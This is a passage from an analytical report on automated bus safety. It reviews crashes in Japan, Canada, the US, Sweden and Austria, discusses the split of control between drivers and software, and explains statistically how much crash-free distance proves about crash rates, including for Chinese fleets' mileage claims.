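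Toyota and the organisers reviewed the roles of pedestrians, vehicles and guards, and the service resumed on 31 August (Toyota, 2021). The buses had more safety staff and louder warning sounds, operators had more control over them, and the organisers provided more guards. These changes addressed more of the committee's eventual findings than disciplining the driver would have.

### Mode confusion and manual driving

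A driver can lose track of whether the software is steering. In one of the ministry's cases, a driver accidentally switched a bus to manual on a straight road without noticing, and the bus drifted left and hit a roadside structure. In another, the driver steered around a parked car before a bend and then tried to switch back to automated driving, but the bus did not meet the conditions for switching and stayed in manual. The driver thought the bus was steering itself, and it hit a structure at the bend.

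A small dashboard light is poor protection against this because a driver who believes the switch worked has no reason to look at it. A failed switch should immediately trigger a distinct sound or vibration, and obstacle braking should remain active in both modes. The ministry recommends always using obstacle avoidance and adding warnings that make such mistakes noticeable.

A driver's partial control can also disable a safeguard. In another case, during a preparatory run, the software was steering while the driver worked the pedals. Part of the automated system failed, and the wheels turned the wrong way on a gentle bend. The system should have made a minimal-risk stop, but the driver's partial control prevented it. The driver then steered and braked, but too late to avoid hitting a roadside structure. Before letting a driver and the software share control, an operator should therefore test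 what happens when each automated function fails while a person controls the others.

The most serious injury among the 11 events happened in manual mode. On 16 December 2021, an Olli shuttle in Whitby, Ontario, crossed the opposite lane, left the road and hit a tree. The 23-year-old attendant, who was alone on board, suffered life-threatening injuries. He later left hospital, and police expected him to make a full recovery. They found that the shuttle's automated safety systems were off because it was in manual mode, according to the police releases in *Durham Police*, published by Today's Northumberland.

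That explains why the shuttle did not brake for the tree, but not why it left the road. The cause may have been a mistake by the attendant, a failure of the controls or something else. INdurham's *Whitby autonomous bus was in manual mode at the time of crash* (2022) reported that the police were still investigating three weeks later and that the province's labour ministry was also involved. The shuttle's speed was capped at 20 km/h, but neither account gives its speed on impact. Hitting a tree at 20 km/h involves as much energy per kilogram as falling 1.6 metres, which can easily cause severe injuries.

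Durham Region Transit said the shuttle was out of service at the time. But running a bus line includes trips without passengers, and an operator that counts only crashes in passenger service would leave this one out. Toronto ended its own trial of an Olli shuttle the following month, though the timing alone does not establish a connection. The City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Case Study* (2022) attributes the decision to delays outside the project's control and does not name the Whitby crash.

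In Yahiko, Japan, in 2026, a bus hit and injured two pedestrians after switching from automated to manual driving. The system had detected people ahead before the switch. OECD's *Pedestrians Injured in Autonomous Bus Accident in Yahiko, Japan*, an AI-generated summary of news reports, mentions possible human error and says the service stopped for an investigation. It does not establish whether the system requested the takeover or the driver chose it, or how long the driver had before the collision. These details matter because avoiding a pedestrian is much harder for a driver who has only just taken over.

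### Vehicles that ran into the bus

The best-documented collision caused mainly by another driver took place in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, a Navya shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. A lorry was reversing across the street into an alley. The shuttle detected it 45 metres away, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about three metres short, as its engineers had programmed it to do for any obstacle. The attendant pressed an emergency-stop button just before the shuttle stopped. Eleven seconds later, the lorry's front tyre hit the shuttle.

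The attendant and passengers had waved at the lorry driver, but the hand-held controller needed to sound the horn or drive the shuttle manually was in a storage compartment. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) gives two probable causes: the driver reversed into the alley, and he expected the shuttle to stop far enough away. According to the report, the attendant not being in a position to take manual control contributed to the collision. The operator, Keolis, then required attendants to take out the controller at the start of every trip and keep it available.

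In Gothenburg in 2026, a tram hit the back of an automated bus that had just braked, also on the bus's first day with passengers. Nobody was injured, according to OECD's *Self-Driving Bus Collides with Tram on First Passenger Day in Gothenburg*, another AI-generated summary. It does not give the reason for the braking. A careful driver would also have braked for a pedestrian stepping out, but if the software reacted to a shadow, it created the danger.

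How hard the bus braked matters as well. Suppose a tram is following a bus, both at 30 km/h, and the tram driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the bus brakes at 1.5 m/s², the tram needs a gap of about four metres to avoid a collision. If the bus brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 18 metres. A needless hard stop can therefore cause a collision from behind as well as a fall on board.

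In a similar case in one of the Japanese trials, an automated bus was turning left when it detected a pedestrian and stopped inside the junction. An ordinary city bus behind it, whose driver was preparing to overtake, hit its rear window. The ministry suggested that the city bus driver had not realised that an automated bus might behave differently from one driven by a human. It still classified the case as unrelated to the automated driving functions.

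In Washington in 2026, a Tesla driver trying to change lanes hit the back of an automated bus during a demonstration for transport officials. A spokesman for Beep, the company that produced the bus, blamed an illegal lane change and said that the bus had "operated appropriately in the moment" (Washington Post, *Officials showed off a robo-bus in D.C*, 2026). Damage was minor, and nobody called the police. Beep reviewed the event and put the bus back into service.

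### "Not at fault" and avoidable

Traffic law assigns responsibility to whoever breaks a rule, but a careful bus driver avoids many collisions that would have been another person's fault. The table extends the UN's careful-driver test to include the driver's behaviour before the danger became acute.

| Event | View of fault | Would a careful driver probably have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Police cited the lorry driver | Yes, by using the horn or keeping farther back |
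| Washington | Beep blamed the car driver | No, unless the bus braked without good reason |
| Gothenburg | None in the summary | Depends on why and how hard the bus braked |
| Japanese junction | Classified as unrelated to automation | Perhaps, by waiting before the junction |
| Vienna | Operator's account pointed to the pedestrian | Depends on whether she was visibly approaching |
| Tokyo | Police blamed the supervising driver | Yes, by stopping about a second earlier |

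The "not at fault" defence fails most clearly in the Las Vegas crash. The lorry moved about three metres in 11 seconds, an average of 1 km/h. A bus driver could have sounded the horn almost at once. If the road behind was clear, backing up five metres at 3 km/h would have taken six seconds, leaving five to decide and change direction. Stopping farther away would have been easier still. The shuttle operated as programmed and within the law, but its program kept the same three-metre gap from a reversing lorry as from a parked car.

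The attendant told investigators that manual mode was not designed for emergencies, which was consistent with Keolis's policy, so it is hard to blame him personally for the result. This is a good reason to hold the designers and operator to the standard of an ordinary bus, whose driver always has a horn and a reverse gear.

Beep's claim is more plausible. A driver can do little about a car that changes lanes and hits the back of the bus, and accelerating suddenly could injure passengers. But the claim is based on the company's own review. Speed and braking data from the ten seconds before the impact, along with video from behind, would show whether the bus had slowed unexpectedly.

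Accounts of a collision in Vienna on 18 July 2019 differ on whether a Navya bus hit a woman or she walked into it. The woman, aged about 30, suffered scratches to her knee. Bloomberg, citing Austria's state broadcaster, reported that the bus struck her at 12 km/h. A spokeswoman for the city's transport company cited witnesses who said that the woman was wearing headphones and looking at her phone. The Local's *Smartphone zombie halts Vienna driverless bus test* (2019) reported that she walked into the bus, which then stopped by itself.

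Even if the second account is right, it is unclear whether the crash was avoidable. At 12 km/h, a bus that takes half a second to react can stop in about 4.4 metres with gentle braking. If the woman had walked steadily towards the road for several seconds, a careful driver would probably have slowed down or sounded the horn, but no driver could have done much if she had turned suddenly into the side of the bus as it passed. The transit authority suspended the trial while it investigated, but these early reports do not give the outcome.

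After a crash, an operator should publish two judgements, one on legal responsibility and one on what a careful driver would have done. Someone other than the supplier should make the second judgement, using the recorded data. Otherwise an operator whose buses are repeatedly hit from behind could report that they were never at fault and leave their braking unchanged.

### Comparing the causes

The 11 events injured nine people. Five were hurt in Hachioji, Columbus and Vienna while the system was apparently driving. The other four were hurt in Tokyo, Whitby and Yahiko after a person had taken partial or full control. The three collisions in which another vehicle hit the bus injured nobody. These numbers are much too small and selective to show which mode is safer. Reporters are more likely to cover a crash on a service's first day, as in Las Vegas and Gothenburg, than a similar one a year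 later.

The Japanese ministry's counts have a similar limitation. The ministry knew of one incident related to automated functions in its trials in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024, and attributed the increase to the growth of the trials. In 2024 it also knew of ten other incidents and four vehicle faults that it considered unrelated to automation. The rear-window collision shows how much these totals depend on classification. Comparing the totals with distance travelled is a separate problem.

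All six of the ministry's examples related to automation involve a misunderstanding or an awkward division of work between a person and the system. One driver controlled the steering but not the accelerator, and another believed a switch had worked when it had not. In Tokyo, the driver released the bus without checking the crossing again, and the software then stopped monitoring the pavement. More training would help with some of this, but simplifying the controls is likely to help more, since Toyota's drivers had already received about 33 hours of driving instruction at the company's training centre and 98 hours of online classes.

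For a Chinese bus with a safety officer, the simplest arrangement would be to give the officer full control, with an unmistakable signal, whenever they steer or brake firmly. The system should keep braking for obstacles unless the officer deliberately overrides it, and should return to automated driving only after confirming that the switch has worked. The ministry also says past incidents were caused partly by training that forbade drivers to use controls such as the accelerator, so officers should practise using every control they might need.

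These measures would not have prevented the swerve in Hachioji, where even an alert driver had almost no time to react. In Las Vegas, the attendant had no horn, and better software would not have changed that. An operator therefore has to check the software, the vehicle and the staff's working arrangements separately for weaknesses, even though a single crash may involve all three.

### How long an investigation takes

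Shanghai's five-day deadline for analysing a serious event is long enough to decide whether the remaining buses should keep running, but too short to establish the cause of a complicated crash. In Komatsu, attempts to reproduce the steering fault began eight days after the crash and ended a month after it, and the city published its findings after 76 days. The official report on Las Vegas took 20 months, and the one on the Paralympic village took two years.

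A Chinese authority could treat the five-day analysis as provisional and require a fuller one within about three months. Until then, the operator would need to preserve the vehicle, its software version and its complete records. The Las Vegas investigators confirmed the manufacturer's account using footage from the shuttle's own cameras and from a separate camera that Keolis had installed inside it. An authority could ask for a similar independent recorder on every bus, with a microphone and a view of the passengers.

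Incident reporting should also cover near misses. When the US regulator allowed Keolis to import the Las Vegas shuttle, it required reports within 24 hours of crashes, near misses and difficult situations that the system could not handle without changes. Such reports could reveal that a bus had swerved and recovered before another bus swerves and hits a tree.

Most crashes will never receive a full national investigation. In April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only two completed cases, the Las Vegas shuttle and the Uber car in Tempe. Local reports are therefore important. Komatsu's is only a few pages long, but it gives the control mode, the failed component, the unsuccessful attempts to reproduce the fault and the changes made before service resumed. Chinese cities could publish reports with the same details.

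## What kilometres without a crash can prove

Operators of automated buses often cite the distance their vehicles have covered without a crash. That distance puts an upper limit on the buses' true crash rate. For most fleets, the limit is still too high to show that automated buses are safer than ordinary ones.

### Deriving the limit

Suppose a bus has the same small chance r of crashing in every kilometre, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of covering n kilometres without a crash is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

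e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives the same rule from an example in ISO 21448, the international standard on safety of the intended functionality. For 99 per cent confidence, the rule uses 4.6 instead of 3.

A fleet of 20 minibuses, each driving 100 km a day, covers 730,000 km in a year. A year without a crash would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only crash rates above about 4.1 per million km (3/730,000). A fleet that averaged one crash per million km would still have a 48 per cent chance of completing the year without one.

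One crash in the same distance raises the limit to 4.7/n, or 6.5 per million km. The operator can't then extend the test until the average looks acceptable, because that gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. If engineers change the software after the crash, the kilometre count restarts at zero.

### Ordinary buses as a benchmark

Hong Kong's accident figures count only accidents with an injury. According to the Hong Kong Transport Department, public buses there drove 789 million km in 2024 and had 3.07 accident involvements per million km. Public light buses, which are minibuses without standing passengers, had a rate of 2.77. New Lantao Bus Company's *Bus Accident Data* (2026) gives a lower rate for one small operator. *FTA Safety Update* (Edwards and Glendon, 2026) gives preliminary US figures for the year to September 2025, converted here from miles of passenger service.

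| Benchmark | Event counted | Rate per million km | Distance needed without such an event | Time for 20 minibuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong public buses, 2024 | Involvement in an injury accident | 3.07 | 1.0 million km | 1.3 years |
| Hong Kong public light buses, 2024 | Involvement in an injury accident | 2.77 | 1.1 million km | 1.5 years |
| New Lantao Bus, 2024 | Injury accident | 1.48 | 2.0 million km | 2.8 years |
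| US transit buses | Collision with a person | 0.107 | 28 million km | 38 years |
| US transit buses | Death | 0.024 | 125 million km | 172 years |

The 20 minibuses could show a lower accident rate than the Hong Kong averages in less than two years, but they could never gather useful evidence about deaths this way. The result also depends on which operator and year they are compared with. New Lantao had five accidents in 2023, a rate of 0.68 per million km, and 12 in 2024. A fleet as safe as New Lantao was in 2023 would have a 61 per cent chance of driving 730,000 km in a year without an accident.

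None of these benchmarks matches a Chinese automated route closely. Hong Kong's public buses also use fast roads, whereas Shenzhen's B888 averages about 10 km/h through a crowded centre. Low speed makes crashes less severe, but a bus on dense streets passes more pedestrians and cyclists per kilometre. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) deals with this for robotaxis by using human crash rates for the same vehicle types, road types and locations.

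Guangzhou could make an even closer comparison on routes B1 and 383, where conventional and automated buses serve the same stops. The comparison should cover the same hours, so that night driving doesn't affect the results for only one type of bus. But ten automated buses driving 100 km a day would cover 365,000 km a year. At Hong Kong's rate for public buses, they would have about one injury accident in that distance, too few for a comparison. Closer matching leaves fewer kilometres to compare, so an operator has to rely more on common events such as hard stops.

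A record of collisions also leaves out many injuries. The Hong Kong Transport Department's *Franchised Bus Traffic Accidents* puts passengers at about 64 per cent of casualties in accidents involving the city's franchised buses, and 76 per cent of those passengers were hurt without a collision. So about half of all casualties were passengers hurt without a collision. The department's *Vehicle Involvement Rates by Selected Class of Vehicle 2024* gives public buses 1.53 involvements per million km in accidents with a collision and 1.54 in accidents without one, compared with 2.14 and 0.63 for light buses. Light buses seat every passenger, which probably explains part of the difference. An operator comparing its buses with these totals has to count falls as well as collisions.

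### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that the crash rate stays constant and that one crash doesn't make another more likely. A software update can change the rate. If the 20 minibuses get a new version every three months, each version covers only 182,500 km, and driving that distance without a crash gives an upper limit of 16 crashes per million km. Adding the four quarters together is valid only if no update made the bus less safe. Engineers can partly test this by replaying old sensor recordings through the new software, though Betschinske and colleagues warn that the recordings may not represent a bus with different sensors. A replay also isn't a closed-loop test, because the new software's decisions can't change what happens in the recording.

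A crash-free total can hide a dangerous route if most of the distance was driven on easy ones. Suppose the minibuses drive 90 per cent of their distance in a quiet business park and the rest in an old town centre. The centre then accounts for 73,000 km, which supports an upper limit of only 41 crashes per million km there. Places can differ greatly. Sekadakis, Ziakopoulos and Yannis, in *Evaluating Safety Performance of Automated Shuttles Through Hard Braking Analysis*, counted decelerations above 3 m/s² at ten European sites. The average ranged from fewer than 0.1 a day in Linköping, Sweden, to more than 15 in Klagenfurt, Austria. Under the assumptions behind the 3/n rule, the variance of the daily counts would equal their mean, but it was 20 times as large.

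Safety officers prevent some of the crashes that the software would cause. If the software alone would cause ten crashes per million km and officers prevent 80 per cent of them, the 20 minibuses have a 23 per cent chance of a year without a crash. Without the officers, they would average about seven crashes a year. A crash-free record with officers on board is evidence about the software and officers together, so an operator that removes the officers needs new evidence.

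American robotaxi data give reason not to assume that a good safety record with supervised cars will carry over to driverless ones. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) put the crash rate of supervised automated cars in San Francisco at 9.8 per million km, almost the same as for human Uber drivers. With no driver, Waymo's cars crashed 8.8 times per million km, while those of Cruise, another robotaxi company, crashed 36 times per million km in its pilot and 40 in its later service. The figures come from different reporting systems, so they don't measure how many crashes safety drivers had prevented.

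A crash rate depends on which crashes are counted as well as on how the vehicle drives. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reported 15 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise in California from 2015 to 2019, against about 4.4 for American passenger cars. But California required companies to report damage of any amount, whereas human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if the damage reaches $1,000, according to IIHS, a road safety institute funded by American insurers. The automated totals therefore include scrapes that a human driver would not usually have had to report.

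The number of people hurt can rise even when the number of accidents falls. New Lantao's accidents fell from eight in 2022 to five in 2023, while the number of passengers it recorded as hurt after losing their balance rose from one to 18.

### What takeovers and near misses add

Takeovers are much more common than crashes, so their rate can be estimated from fewer kilometres. If officers take over once every 2,000 km, the 20 minibuses together have about one takeover a day. If takeovers fell from 30 in the month before an update to 15 in the month after, that would be fairly good evidence that something had changed. The fleet would probably have no crashes to compare in either month.

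A drop in takeovers may not come from better software, however. Officers also take over less often when they have come to trust the bus, when they are tired, or when their employer treats every takeover as a failure. Companies also count different events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts every event that ends automated driving as a disengagement, while some California rules count only certain safety-related ones. A company could publish a higher rate simply because it includes an operator taking the wheel to park.

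To learn more from its takeovers, Waymo simulated what would have happened without each one. It did this for more than 6.1 million miles of driving and reported the simulated contacts alongside real ones. If the 20 minibuses had 365 takeovers in a year without a crash, and simulation showed that four would otherwise have ended in a collision, the estimated rate without officers would be four collisions in 730,000 km, or 5.5 per million km, with an upper limit of about 12.5. This estimate is far more useful to an operator planning to remove officers than the zero in the crash record, though it depends on how well the simulator predicts what the cyclist or driver would have done next.

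A bus can record hard braking without relying on anyone's judgement. Sekadakis and colleagues found 4,820 hard stops in 1,796 site-days, an average of 2.7 per site-day. After allowing for differences between sites, an average speed 1 km/h higher was associated with 34 per cent more hard stops. But a site-day may mean one shuttle running for three hours or several running all day. Without the distance driven, these figures can't be compared with those for the London buses, where drivers' braking reached 4 m/s² about once every 300 km.

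Japan's trials have the same difficulty. The transport ministry counted five automation-related incidents in 2024, but calculating a rate also requires the distance the trial buses drove. Comparable crash or takeover rates for shuttles remain scarce, which is why much of the evidence above comes from cars.

Extreme value analysis is a way to estimate the crash rate from near misses. Engineers record how close the bus came to hitting someone in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest cases and extend it to the point of contact. Betschinske and colleagues cite studies of ordinary driving in which this method needed much less distance than the 3/n rule and gave results consistent with traffic statistics. But the results depended heavily on how closeness was measured. For a bus, the gap to the nearest person would be a poor measure, because every well-executed stop brings the bus within centimetres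 of people at the kerb. The braking needed to avoid a collision would be a better measure.

### The Chinese mileage claims

According to UITP, Guangzhou's automated buses had "zero liability safety incidents" up to the end of October 2025. The next table compares that claim with other published totals. Its last column assumes that no event of the stated kind occurred, but this has been claimed only for Guangzhou and Shanghai's Fengpu line.

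| Record | Vehicles covered | Distance | Safety result given | 95% upper limit per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, to October 2025 | Buses | 2.35 million km | No at-fault incidents | 1.3 at-fault incidents |
| Lingang, Shanghai, 2025 | 15 "smart buses" | 429,000 km | — | 7.0 accidents, if there were none |
| Fengpu line, Shanghai | Automated buses on a bus rapid transit line | 45,000 km | No accidents | 67 accidents |
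| Shanghai, cumulative to 2025 | All types | 34.55 million km | — | — |
| China, to December 2026 | All types | Over 220 million km | — | — |

Guangzhou's claim covers only incidents for which the operator was liable. A record of no injuries at all would be impressive, because Hong Kong's light buses would have had between six and seven injury accidents in the same 2.35 million km, and luck alone would be unlikely to explain the difference. New Lantao had 40 buses involved in accidents from 2020 to 2024, and it attributed eight of those cases to factors unrelated to the driver. Excluding those eight lowers its yearly rate to between about 0.5 and 1.4 per million km. Guangzhou's upper limit of 1.3 is within that range, so its record does not show that its buses cause fewer accidents than this ordinary operator's.

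Counting only at-fault incidents probably makes the safety record of automated buses look better by more than it does for conventional ones. In 41 per cent of the 168 crashes in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, the automated car had stopped, and in another 10 per cent it was slowing down. The other driver will often be legally at fault in such a crash, as in Las Vegas. UITP's account also doesn't make clear whether a passenger's fall would count as a liability incident, or how much of the distance the buses drove in automated mode.

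Guangzhou's minibuses carry few people, so their record is much weaker evidence of safety per passenger than per kilometre. Even if none of the 1.23 million passengers had been hurt, the upper limit on the injury rate would be 2.4 per million passengers. New Lantao's yearly rate for passengers hurt by doors or by losing their balance ranged from 0.03 to 0.51 per million.

The record also does not transfer directly to the 8.5-metre buses on B1 and 383. 龚 (2026) reported in *科技广州新观察* that in March 2026 the minibuses in daily service were 5.5 metres long, while a larger bus approved for 64 people was still being tested. The larger bus has a different weight, turning path and passenger load, so its crash-free kilometres should be counted separately, starting from when it entered service.

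The Shanghai figures come from the city working group's 2025 report. Fengpu's accident-free record is too short to be informative, because ordinary buses with Hong Kong's accident rate would have an 87 per cent chance of covering 45,000 km without an accident. The report does not give an accident count for Lingang or the share of the 429,000 km that the software drove.

The citywide total of 34.55 million km covers 932 vehicles, including robotaxis and heavy lorries. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) presents it as one year's driving, but the Chinese report describes it as cumulative. Even if the total includes the two bus services' distances, they make up only 1.4 per cent of it.

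China's national total is large enough in principle to support some conclusions about deaths, but Xinhua gives no crash count and doesn't separate buses from other vehicles. The country has issued more than 20,000 test plates, so each plate averages about 11,000 km, and the total distance is spread over many designs and software versions. A good record for lorries on a port road would be very weak evidence that a minibus is safe at a crowded stop.

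Waymo's total is more useful. By March 2026 its cars had driven 220.6 million miles (355 million km) without a human driver, about 150 times the distance Guangzhou's buses had covered by October 2025. Waymo also publishes its crash rates alongside human benchmarks. However, this evidence covers only one company's cars and does not include buses.

Other bus suppliers also publish distances without crash counts. South Korea's Autonomous A2Z had reached 1,023,355 km by 15 May 2026, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Autonomous A2Z surpasses 1 million km with Level 4 driverless shuttle ROii*. Even with no crashes, the upper limit on its crash rate would be 2.9 per million km, slightly above the rate for Hong Kong's light buses.

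### Combining scenarios with road data

Road distance alone is a weak test for a small fleet, so engineers can use Op den Camp and de Gelder's method, which multiplies how often a situation occurs on the road by the chance that it leads to a crash in simulation. The frequency and the chance of a crash then each need an upper limit.

Suppose the 20 minibuses record 146 encounters in 730,000 km with pedestrians who step out close ahead from behind a stopped bus, and the simulated bus hits nobody in 10,000 runs of this situation. To keep 95 per cent confidence overall, engineers can allow a 2.5 per cent chance of error in each of the two estimates. The upper limits are then 172 encounters, or 2.4 per 10,000 km, and 3.7 collisions per 10,000 simulated runs. Multiplying the two rates gives at most 0.09 collisions per million km, or one every 11.5 million km. That is nearly 50 times lower than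 the limit from the road record alone.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The simulated encounters have the same mix of speeds, distances, weather and people as the real ones. If the simulation contains too few running children, the estimate will be too low.
- The simulator reproduces detection and braking accurately. If the true chance of a collision is five times the simulated one, the final rate is also five times higher.
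- The bus will continue to meet pedestrians in this way as often as it did during the recording. A software update that makes it pass stopped buses faster can turn an easy encounter into a close one.
- The minibuses' sensors noticed every encounter. A pedestrian whom the perception software missed may be absent from the count, so an independent camera is a better source.

Engineers can repeat the calculation for cyclists, doors, falls and every other listed hazard, then add up the results. They also have to include faults, such as two computers failing together, which ordinary traffic scenarios do not cover.

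The remaining risk comes from situations that nobody has listed. Simulation provides no direct evidence about these, so only road driving can set a strict upper limit on the crash rate. After a year without a crash, that limit is still 4.1 crashes per million km. To claim a lower total rate, the developer has to argue that unlisted situations are rare or rarely dangerous. This is one reason Betschinske and colleagues found no method that could fully replace road driving.

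The developer can support the argument by checking the list against new recordings from the route, as long as they cover every season and time of day.
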